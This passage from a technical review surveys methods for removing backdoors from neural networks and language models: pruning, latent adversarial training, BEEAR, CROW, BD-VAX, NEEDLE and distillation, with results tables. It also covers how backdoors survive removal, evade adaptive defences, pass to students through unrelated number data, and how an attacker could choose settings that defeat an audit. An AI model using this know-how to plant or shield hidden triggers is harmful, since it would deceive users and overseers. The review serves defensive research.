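The perturbation method is also sensitive to its settings. Against the blended pattern, ε = 0.4 with one optimization step left an ASR of 0.5%, but the same ε with ten steps left 31%, and ε = 0.1 with one step left 65%. Wu and Wang propose tuning α on an attack the developer knows and using the same value against others, which worked in their tests. Pruning without the perturbation term also lowered the ASR once they had removed more than 5% of the neurons, but accuracy fell significantly too, because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons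 with useful ones.

A later benchmark gives some reason to discount the headline figures for any single method. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran 122,236 experiments with 16 mitigation methods, eight attacks and four network architectures. The methods' performance varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer ones did not substantially improve on two influential earlier methods.

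### Recent backdoors that pruning left in place

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, tested fine-pruning on a backdoor with a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The attacker could alter training data but did not know the victim model's architecture or training method. The defender had clean images equal to 1% of the dataset and could lose at most 2% of ordinary accuracy. The team also tested plain fine-tuning and neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the model to match the internal attention maps of a cleaned copy.

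| Share of training images poisoned | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 65.3% (−7.7) | 65.2% (−7.8) | 67.1% (−4.9) |
| 0.39% | 81.9% (−3.9) | 82.2% (−3.6) | 81.1% (−4.7) |
| 0.62% | 85.5% (−5.8) | 87.7% (−3.6) | 84.3% (−7.0) |

The table gives the remaining ASR, with the change in percentage points in brackets. In five of the nine cases the ASR fell by less than 5 points, and it never fell by more than 7.8. Fine-pruning did no better than fine-tuning. The accuracy limit probably accounts for some of this, since harsher settings might have removed more. The result is worrying because Lin and colleagues optimized their triggers for invisibility and success, not for surviving removal. In a plot of the network's later layers, clean and triggered images largely overlapped, as one would expect if both kinds of input use the same neurons.

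*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take both images and text, suggests a more specific reason for such failures. It compared how fine-tuning changes a model's weights with and without a backdoor. Most of the main directions of change were similar in both cases, but the backdoor consistently diverted one, leaving it nearly at right angles to the main directions found without a backdoor. Removing the diverted direction brought the ASR to 0%. Keeping only that direction gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also relied on the directions that serve the ordinary task.

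They then measured how much of the backdoor's direction survives a defence:

r = Σ_l ‖(ΔW'_l)ᵀ D_l‖² / Σ_l ‖ΔW_lᵀ D_l‖²

The ratio r compares the total strength of the backdoor's directions, D_l, before and after the defence, where ΔW_l is the change that fine-tuning made to layer l and ΔW'_l is what remains of that change after the defence. If r is 1, the defence left the total strength unchanged. For clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods, including fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning, r was at least 0.93, and some of these defences amplified the directions. A direction in weight space generally involves many neurons, so deleting a few of them removes little of it.

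Yang and colleagues propose projecting the diverted directions out of the weights, which lowered r to at most 0.17 and the attack success rate to nearly zero. However, the defender needs the weights from before the attack to compute ΔW. The method therefore suits a clean base model that someone else has fine-tuned, but doesn't help a developer who suspects the base model itself.

### Attention heads that carry a backdoor

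A developer could also prune a language model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Several studies have traced backdoors to a few of these heads. *Backdoor Collapse* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that replaced a single head's learned attention with an even spread over all earlier tokens. In the critical layers, this cut the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

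The thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies attention heads whose attention drifts to the trigger. Deleting one type of these heads raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22.29%, though the thesis presents this as analysis, not as a defence. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that a trigger makes certain heads attend to the same tokens in nearly the same way. It proposes realigning and fine-tuning those heads instead of deleting them.

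The head experiments in *Backdoor Collapse* and the thesis used the trigger to identify which heads mattered, so they don't show that a developer who doesn't know the trigger could simply remove those heads. A head that matters to a backdoor may also just pass along the information that the trigger is present, as it would for any other word.

### Pruning language models without the trigger

Pruning has so far been unreliable on language models when the defender lacks the trigger, partly because the original rule fits these models poorly. Liu and colleagues tested networks whose neurons output exactly zero when idle, but the feed-forward layers of current language models mostly use smoother activation functions, so their neurons are rarely fully dormant. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes the closest substitute, a compression method called Wanda that a defender can reuse. Wanda scores each weight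 w by |w| · |a|, where a is the weight's input activation on a small set of harmless prompts, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A language model also has many abilities that a few hundred prompts will not exercise, so a neuron that is quiet on every prompt might belong to a backdoor or to a language missing from the set.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT, a small text model from 2018, without using the trigger. One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure and the other to a biblical or poetic style. After ordinary fine-tuning, the sentence-structure trigger still flipped the model's verdict on 41.7% of negative reviews, and the style trigger on 35.4%. The best pruning method for each lowered these figures to 31.7% and 28.1%. Fine-tuning at a higher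 learning rate without pruning lowered them to 33.4% and 28.2%. The differences between pruning and the higher learning rate are smaller than the variation between runs, so the main gain from pruning was up to 1.5 points of extra accuracy.

In the broadest test on current models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026, *ToxScreen*) applied five pruning strategies to a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of the relevant parts. They expected pruning to damage the backdoor before general ability, because the backdoor would sit in a small, separate circuit while general ability is spread widely.

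This was roughly true for backdoors that switch off refusals. Deleting half the attention heads lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Deleting half of all individual weights lowered the ASR to about 2%, but MMLU fell to around 0.30, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. No developer could sell a model after a loss this large. Fine-tuning might restore some of the ability, but further training can also bring back a backdoor that seemed to be gone.

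Contrary to expectation, pruning did not reliably remove backdoors that made the model's tone strongly negative. Removing half of the heads or layers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. With 90% removed, the models scored at about chance level on MMLU, and the ASR rose to 61–81%. Some of that rise may reflect how the language model used to judge tone rated garbled text. Even so, a developer who kept pruning to be safe could have ended up with a useless model that still had its backdoor.

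More targeted pruning does better when the developer can guess what the backdoor does. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then delete the neurons most closely tied to that effect. They report that removing 0.1% of the neurons in six open-weight models cut the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms and kept 97% of normal performance on average.

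Whether this would work on an unknown backdoor depends on what the token search finds. In preliminary tests on two models, the same team found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoor, so an approximate match may be enough. But Hughes and colleagues' gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead, which are strings that bypass a model's refusals without using a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues also found that jailbreaks and backdoors work through different mechanisms, so deleting the neurons behind a jailbreak could leave the backdoor intact. The search also has to start from harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, and the developer would have no such request for a backdoor like the one in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, which leaked credentials during ordinary work.

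## Can latent adversarial training remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Searching for a trigger is hard because the number of possible token sequences is enormous and an optimizer cannot move gradually between discrete tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this search by perturbing the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. If a trigger works by pushing the activations into an unusual state, an optimizer may be able to reach a similar state directly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the hope that a perturbation may activate a hidden failure with no example in the training data.

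### How the attack on activations works

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the method as one optimization problem inside another. Split the model at some layer into a lower part f, which turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and an upper part g, which turns those activations into an output. For prompts x_i with desired answers y_i, the objective is:

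min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

The inner maximization looks for a perturbation δ_i that makes the model perform worst on example i. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the desired answer despite the perturbation. The norm bound ε limits the length of δ_i. Without it, the optimizer could replace the activations with nonsense, and training on those activations would improve the model little. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds the perturbation to the input instead of the activations.

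The usual way to solve the inner problem is projected gradient descent, which repeats this update:

δ_i ← Π_ε(δ_i + α ∇_δ L)

Here α is the step size, and Π_ε shrinks δ_i back to length ε if the update makes it longer than ε. After repeating this update several times, the program takes an ordinary training step on the weights and moves on to the next batch.

The toy backdoor unit that clean fine-tuning could not change shows why latent adversarial training might help. The unit outputs max(0, u · h − b), where h is now the vector of activations that reaches it. Suppose u = (3, 4), b = 10, and a clean prompt gives h = (1, 0). Then u · h is 3 and the unit outputs zero. Because u has length 5, a perturbation of length ε can raise u · h by at most 5ε. With ε = 1, u · h can reach only 8, so the unit stays off. With ε = 2, the perturbation (1.2, 1.6) raises u · h to 13, so the unit outputs 3 and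 the planted behaviour appears. The unit's weights then receive a gradient, so training can change them.

Even when such a perturbation exists, gradient search may miss it. While the unit is off, it gives δ no gradient either, so the optimizer reaches the perturbation only if something else moves the activations in that direction. The smoother activation functions of current language models should give the search more gradient to follow, but they don't guarantee that it finds the backdoor.

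The search can also end at activations that no real prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by clipping the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch. This may weaken backdoor removal, because a trigger could produce activations outside the range of clean prompts, and the clipped search couldn't reach them.

The objective above is the untargeted form of LAT, in which the optimizer may spoil the answer in any way it can. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form. The defender supplies an example ỹ_i of bad behaviour for each prompt, and the inner problem becomes:

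min_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i)

The outer problem is the same in targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT). Untargeted LAT doesn't require the defender to know what the backdoor does, but many perturbations can easily spoil an answer, and most of them probably don't involve the backdoor. A targeted search is more likely to activate the backdoor if the defender has guessed the planted behaviour at least roughly.

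### Mixed results without a target

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7B-chat. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings because tokens cannot be changed gradually.

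Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and backdoor removal than adversarial training did in both the image and text classifiers. Measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, the improvement was 68% for image backdoors triggered by a pasted patch, 1.5% for image backdoors triggered by natural features, and 1.0% for the text classifier.

The chat model is closest to the case here. Each of its backdoors produced a nonsensical string in response to a keyword. The team perturbed the fourth of 32 layers while fine-tuning on 10,000 desirable examples, and repeated this with a second dataset. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other, although the backdoors were identical. In some configurations, and at some stopping times, all three treatments made a backdoor more entrenched. The team measured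 the model's loss on the planted string, so how often the trigger still worked is also unknown from these results.

Casper and colleagues describe latent adversarial training (LAT) as less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training. They found no principled way to choose the perturbation size. This is discouraging for a proved stage, because its settings are fixed in advance.

### Targeted attacks on five backdoored models

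Sheshadri and colleagues obtained much stronger results with the targeted form. They tested it on five language models that other researchers had backdoored by tampering with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a particular keyword.

The treatment was preference training. For a prompt x with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the loss under a perturbation δ is:

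L_defence = −log σ( β log [P_θ(y | x, δ) / P_ref(y | x)] − β log [P_θ(ỹ | x, δ) / P_ref(ỹ | x)] )

P_θ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, P_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β scales the difference. The attack uses the same formula with y and ỹ exchanged, so the perturbation pushes the model toward preferring the harmful answer, and the weight update pushes it back toward the harmless one.

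The team trained for 1,024 steps at a batch size of 16, or 16,384 preference pairs. It perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, each with its own norm bound, and only at prompt positions. To keep the model useful, it alternated the adversarial training with ordinary preference training on helpful answers. The harmful answers came from a separate public dataset, so the defender never saw what the backdoored model wrote when triggered.

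A reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones then scored the results. Higher scores mean safer answers. On prompts without a trigger, the untreated models averaged between 1.3 and 3.4. The table gives the average scores for four of the five backdoors.

| Trigger | Triggered, before treatment | Triggered, preference training alone | Triggered, with latent attacks | No trigger, with latent attacks |
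|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | +2.7 | +4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Preference training alone left every triggered score below zero. It strengthened the fifth backdoor, triggered by the word "CalatheaOrnata", leaving its score at −12.7. In another variant, the training prompts contained approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. Combining these triggers with latent attacks brought the fifth model's score to +2.4 and slightly improved the ILoveAppleJuice model's score, to +0.7.

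The result was weakest for the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor. Its triggered score rose by 4.6 points but stayed 3.9 below the score without the trigger. The gap had been about 8 points before treatment, so latent attacks closed only about half of it. For the other three backdoors in the table, the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points. So none of these models quite answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The scores are also average rewards, so a score of zero could mean that all of the answers were mediocre or that a minority were very harmful, and that difference matters a lot for a real backdoor.

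Side effects were small. The models scored about 46.5% on MMLU after preference training alone and 46% or slightly less when the training included latent attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the drop as less than one percentage point, but one model trained with approximate triggers fell from 46.4% to 44.1%. Scores on prompts without a trigger stayed above those of the untreated models.

All of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results depended considerably on the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size ε, and the team searched over values of ε in every experiment. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could at best tune ε on a backdoor planted for the purpose and hope that the same value works for the unknown one.

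### A single perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, developed a closely related method at about the same time. They compared the activations of six backdoored models with and without the trigger, at the ninth of 32 layers, and found that the trigger shifted different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their method therefore looks for one perturbation δ that works on all prompts, instead of a separate one for each:

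δ* = argmin_δ (1/N) Σ_i [ L(F(x_i, δ), y_bad) − L(F(x_i, δ), y_i) ]

F(x_i, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the activations of the last five tokens. The x_i are harmful requests, the y_i are refusals, and the unwanted answer y_bad is the word "Sure". The method then trains the model to refuse under δ*, while also training it on ordinary conversations without the perturbation. It alternates between the two steps until the model's score on a conversation benchmark settles. A developer can apply this stopping rule without knowing the trigger.

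For the five of the eight test models that were backdoored through fine-tuning, attack success rates based on a keyword count fell from 82.5–90.8% to 0–9.2%. For two models backdoored through human feedback, the rates fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95.0% to 2.5%. The average reward of these two models with the trigger also came within 0.1 of their reward without it. This is a smaller gap than Sheshadri and colleagues obtained, although the two teams used different test prompts.

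Zeng and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that searching the activations is better than searching for triggers. Their comparison method searched for a universal string of tokens to append to the prompt. When the real trigger was at the end and the search used the right length, this method did about as well as BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start, the ASR was 79.2% after the comparison method and 8.3% after BEEAR. The comparison method also took over 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

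The eighth model was a small version of the code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents*. It wrote exploitable code in 8 of 17 triggered test tasks before treatment and in none afterwards. But with only 17 tasks, zero is statistically compatible with a remaining rate of up to about 16%. The defence also had an unusual advantage, because its 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour came from a held-out part of the dataset that supplied the attack's unsafe code.

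### Does this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*. This is fair on a narrow reading. Like LAT, the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* required recognizing the bad behaviour in order to penalize it, and the obstacle was that nobody could find the prompts that caused it. Latent attacks remove much of that obstacle, and they were effective against backdoors that ordinary preference training had barely affected.

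The claim is too strong for unknown backdoors. Their five models had been trained to comply with harmful requests when triggered, and the training data paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The defender therefore had a good description of what the trigger did, without knowing the trigger itself. A developer with a suspect model knows neither the trigger nor its effect. To use LAT against the backdoor of Zhan and colleagues, a developer would have needed to think of credential theft and write examples of it. Zeng and colleagues expect their own method to be less effective when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's aim, for instance when the defender trains against harmful answers in general but the backdoor produces particular web addresses.

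Latent adversarial training could strengthen some backdoors. For example, researchers commonly plant a trigger that makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A defender who trains the model to refuse under perturbation rewards the same output that the attacker planted. The harmless prompts in the training mix would only partly counteract this, because the model sees them without perturbation.

A developer could respond by running targeted LAT against a long list of behaviours, such as insecure code, credential theft, hostile answers and unwarranted refusals. This seems more promising than using one generic set of harmful requests, and it might be enough for a customer who worries about a few specific outcomes. An adaptive attacker who knew the list would choose a behaviour that wasn't on it, which is a reason to commit to the examples without revealing them. Secrecy doesn't protect against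 a proving attacker, because that attacker helps write the list.

The experiments also don't test LAT against an attacker who prepares for it. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues strengthened their backdoors against later training, as Zhan and colleagues did in 2026. Zeng and colleagues argue that their method makes simple evasion difficult, but they suggest, without testing it, that a backdoor with a less uniform effect on the activations might get past it.

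### Methods that need no description of the behaviour

Two newer defences do not require a description of the bad behaviour. *CROW* (2024) fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset while slightly perturbing its input embeddings, and penalises activations in neighbouring layers for pointing in different directions. The idea is that a backdoor causes an abrupt change between layers, whatever it makes the model say.

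BD-VAX, which Li and Kim introduced in 2026, relies on backdoors that the defender plants. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the defender trains several pairs of model variants, one clean and one backdoored. The differences between their weights indicate which parts of the network tend to carry backdoors. The defender then suppresses those parts in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on clean data. BD-VAX resembles the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, which reports average ASRs of 2.9% to 5.9% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

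Kim and colleagues ran CROW and BD-VAX on two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The planted behaviours were an insult, a refusal of ordinary requests, and the insertion of a secret key into code. Each had two versions, one triggered by a made-up word and one by a statement of the current year. The table gives the ASR after treatment, in per cent, for the word trigger and then the year trigger, with 200 prompts for each. Before treatment, every rate was at least 97.5%.

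| Model and planted behaviour | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 22.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 15 / 0.5 |
| Gemma, refusal | 100 / 100 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 96.5 / 71.5 |
| Gemma, secret key | 98 / 95 | 2.5 / 0 | 29.5 / 12.5 |
| Qwen, insult | 3.5 / 0 | 10.5 / 0.5 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen, refusal | 92 / 99.5 | 92.5 / 93.5 | 54.5 / 3 |
| Qwen, secret key | 98.5 / 99 | 95.5 / 87 | 74 / 33 |

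The insult backdoor was easy to remove, and clean fine-tuning alone was often enough. A developer who tested a removal stage only on backdoors of that kind would be much too confident in it. CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, with an average ASR of 5%, but did little better than clean fine-tuning on Qwen, where the average was 63%. BD-VAX averaged 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen. A developer could not tell in advance which of these results would apply to a suspect model.

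CROW succeeded on Gemma, but it also lowered the model's benchmark performance by an average of 14.8% in relative terms and raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by about 20 percentage points. BD-VAX did not reduce capability on average, and on Qwen it raised benchmark scores by 3.9%.

Kim and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, so their figures call for some caution. Both defences used small amounts of clean data, and longer training might have helped them. But the test was probably too easy in one respect, because the attack had stored each backdoor in a small set of added matrices and the defences continued training those same matrices. In a suspect base model, the backdoor could be anywhere in the weights.

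This comparison did not include BEEAR or LAT, so it does not show how they rank against CROW or BD-VAX. It makes the 2024 results for single methods look less reliable, because a defence that nearly eliminated backdoors in one model family largely failed in another of the same size.

### What a method can do when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, takes the difference between the average activations, and edits the weights so that the edited layers can no longer write along the direction of that difference. NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, with an average relative capability loss below 1%.

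The result is still relevant to LAT because it supports the assumption that a backdoor often acts through a single direction in the activations. This held for three further models, including two in which the attacker had changed all the weights. A perturbation search has a reasonable chance of imitating a backdoor this simple. However, the backdoors in these tests all had fixed triggers and simple responses, and Kim and colleagues note that attackers could design others to evade this kind of removal.

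NEEDLE also suggests why blind removal can damage a model's safety. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the insult backdoor from Gemma increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points when the team did not protect those directions, and by 6 when they did. A developer who does not know the backdoor cannot measure this overlap, so a removal stage would have to test refusals afterwards.

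### Has the behaviour gone or is it only harder to reach?

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind bad behaviour instead of suppressing the behaviour. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. Their most relevant evidence comes from a separate experiment on unlearning, in which they trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, to lose potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security.

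They then tried to restore the knowledge by training for up to 20 iterations on a single batch of two examples. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original after unlearning without latent attacks, and 59.9% after unlearning with them. In one case, ordinary unlearning had lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and retraining on the two examples raised it to 63.0%. With latent attacks, unlearning lowered the score to 26.9%, which is close to guessing, and retraining raised it to 55.4%.

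Latent attacks therefore made relearning harder, but most of the lost ability still came back after very little training. The experiment tested factual knowledge, and a backdoor may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to run LAT last in post-training, if a developer uses it at all, because any later training might restore what it suppressed.

### What a proof would have to fix

In an execution proof of LAT, the procedure P must include the norm bound, the attacked layers, the step size and the number of inner steps. These settings decide whether the stage does anything. With ε = 0, LAT is identical to ordinary fine-tuning, and in the toy example ε = 1 was as useless as zero. A proving attacker who may choose ε could pick a value just too small to activate the backdoor and then truthfully prove that LAT had run. The same attacker could attack layers where the backdoor has little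 effect, or stop the inner search after one step. (More inner steps also mean more computation to prove.)

For targeted LAT, the examples of bad behaviour matter just as much. A commitment fixes the examples but does not show that they are relevant, so somebody other than the developer would have to write or at least inspect them. An auditor could also require the developer to plant a test backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and show that the same settings remove it. This would catch settings too weak to remove the test backdoor, but a stronger backdoor could still survive.

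## Does distillation into a fresh network leave the backdoor behind?

Fine-pruning and latent adversarial training both start from the suspect model's weights and have to find the backdoor in them, or at least disturb it. Distillation into a fresh network instead uses the suspect model as the teacher for a student that starts from random weights. The backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs or the training data.

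Some defences called distillation keep the suspect weights. In *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2024), the student is the suspect network itself, and the teacher is a copy of it fine-tuned on clean data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses the compromised model as the student, in this case a model that predicts many tokens at once. Its method lowered the average ASR from 95% to 1% using 512 clean prompts, but it first required locating the trigger in a suspicious input. Neither study tests whether a backdoor can pass into a new network.

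### Learning from text or from probabilities

In the simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on that text as it would on any other. Let x be a prompt, y_n the nth token of the teacher's answer, y_{<n} the tokens before it, and p_φ the probabilities that a student with weights φ assigns. The loss is:

L_text(φ) = − Σ_n log p_φ(y_n | x, y_{<n})

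Probability matching uses more of what the teacher computes. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability p_T to every token v in its vocabulary, and the student learns to reproduce the whole distribution:

L_prob(φ) = Σ_n Σ_v p_T(v | x, y_{<n}) · log [ p_T(v | x, y_{<n}) / p_φ(v | x, y_{<n}) ]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens.

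The choice of loss matters for backdoors. Suppose that planting a refusal backdoor raised the probability that the teacher opens an ordinary answer with "Sorry" from 0.1% to 0.4%. In a training set of 1,000 sampled answers, about four would open with "Sorry" instead of one, which is hard to tell from chance. With probability matching, the student's training target includes the 0.4% on every prompt.

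Many developers also divide the models' raw scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distributions. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the second has a probability of 1.8% at τ = 1 and 31% at τ = 5, the value that Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens count for more in the loss, so it might make faint traces of a backdoor easier to learn.

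### The argument for a fresh student

In the toy network that clean fine-tuning could not repair, the backdoor unit adds nothing to the output unless the trigger is present. A teacher with the unit and a teacher without it therefore give identical outputs on trigger-free data, so distilling either one on that data with the same random seed produces the same student. The student cannot contain the backdoor, because nothing in its training depended on the backdoor unit.

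This argument is better than any so far for the other procedures, but it requires that the distillation data not contain the trigger and that the backdoor not affect the teacher's outputs on that data. The second condition holds only approximately in a real language model, because planting a backdoor usually shifts weights that ordinary prompts also use. How much of the backdoor transfers to the student is an empirical question.

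### Six existing backdoors

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They distilled each one into a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B, using probability matching on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 300 harmful requests.

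| Trigger | Teacher, triggered | Student, triggered | Student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A statement of the current year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A chosen topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| The word "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Every student's rate of harmful answers stayed below 6%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger did not raise this rate at all, and the largest increase was 3 percentage points, or 9 of the 300 requests. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the triggers hardly ever occurring in the Alpaca instructions.

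The results are less reassuring than they look. Five of the six teachers had an ASR between 10% and 37%, so their students had little backdoor behavior to inherit. Only the "SUDO" teacher had a strong backdoor. The student also began as a chat model with its own safety training, and training it on ordinary instructions was unlikely to weaken its refusals. Backdoors that the same team designed with distillation in mind reached an ASR of about 60% in students.

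### Text passed on less than probabilities

A second experiment, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), used stronger teachers and compared the two forms of distillation directly. Its teachers were trained to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and did so at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model into students of 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model into students of 4 and 2 billion.

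The training data were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or 3,000 sequences of numbers. The table gives the average rate of triggered refusals across the four students, for the trigger that transferred best and for all four triggers together.

| Training of the student | Best-transferring trigger | All four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Text, number sequences | 1.1% | 2.1% |
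| Text, Dolly | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities, number sequences | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities, Dolly | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Students that learned from sampled text refused about as often as before. Students that matched probabilities on Dolly inherited much of the backdoor, although their training data contained no triggered prompts paired with refusals. The trigger that transferred best was designed to survive distillation, but the other three also reached average rates of 21% to 23% in these students. Results varied widely between students; with the best trigger, the rate was 19.0% in the smallest Qwen model and 85.5% in the larger Gemma model.

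It is not obvious why probability matching passed on so much here and so little in De Muri and colleagues' experiments. Stronger teachers probably explain part of the difference, but the "SUDO" teacher was strong too. Refusal may also be easier to pass on than harmful compliance, which the student's own safety training works against, but neither study tested that explanation. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their configurations with only one random seed.

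In their experiment, the teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, and the team at first counted only answers containing that exact sentence. Every student scored 0% on this measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. A developer who checked a student only for the attacker's exact output could wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

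On this evidence, a removal stage should use sampled text, although the student usually learns more from each example with probability matching. Sampled text may not be enough on its own to remove the backdoor if the student trains on a lot of it.

### How traits pass through unrelated data

Distillation data can carry a trait even when they contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference was passed on only when both models came from the same base model.

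A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose the student starts at weights θ_0, and the teacher started there too but has since moved a small distance ε in direction d. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. If the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first update with learning rate η is approximately ηε JᵀJ d. The product of this update with the teacher's direction is:

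d · (ηε JᵀJ d) = ηε ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data are about. It can also pick up traits that never appear in the data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, say that the theory of Cloud and colleagues implies the same conclusion under suitable conditions.

The formula also suggests that a backdoor should not pass to the student if planting it left the outputs on the distillation data unchanged, as in the toy network. J d is then zero, so training does not push the student towards the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues explain their results similarly. They argue that broad knowledge, such as the knowledge of test questions that did pass through number sequences, changes the teacher's outputs in many places, while a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present.

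A backdoor can also pass to a student through data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. They used this model as the teacher and had it write number sequences, which contained no names or French. They then trained three students from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 of these sequences. The students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a female name (15.0% to 38.8% for individual students). They never did so on prompts with a male name or no name, so they had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour.

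Sampled text also passed on this backdoor when there was enough of it. A student trained on 4.5 million number sequences peaked at 17.0% and ended training at 8.5%. It produced no French until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 sequences, which may partly explain their near-zero results for text.

Some choices in this experiment favoured the backdoor's transfer. For the 90,000-sequence runs, the team kept the half of the teacher's answers most characteristic of it, and trained only small added matrices in the attention layers, which made the transfer stronger in several of their experiments. A developer running a removal stage would have no reason to do either. The results show that a backdoor can transfer this way, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would.

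### How much does a different initialization help?

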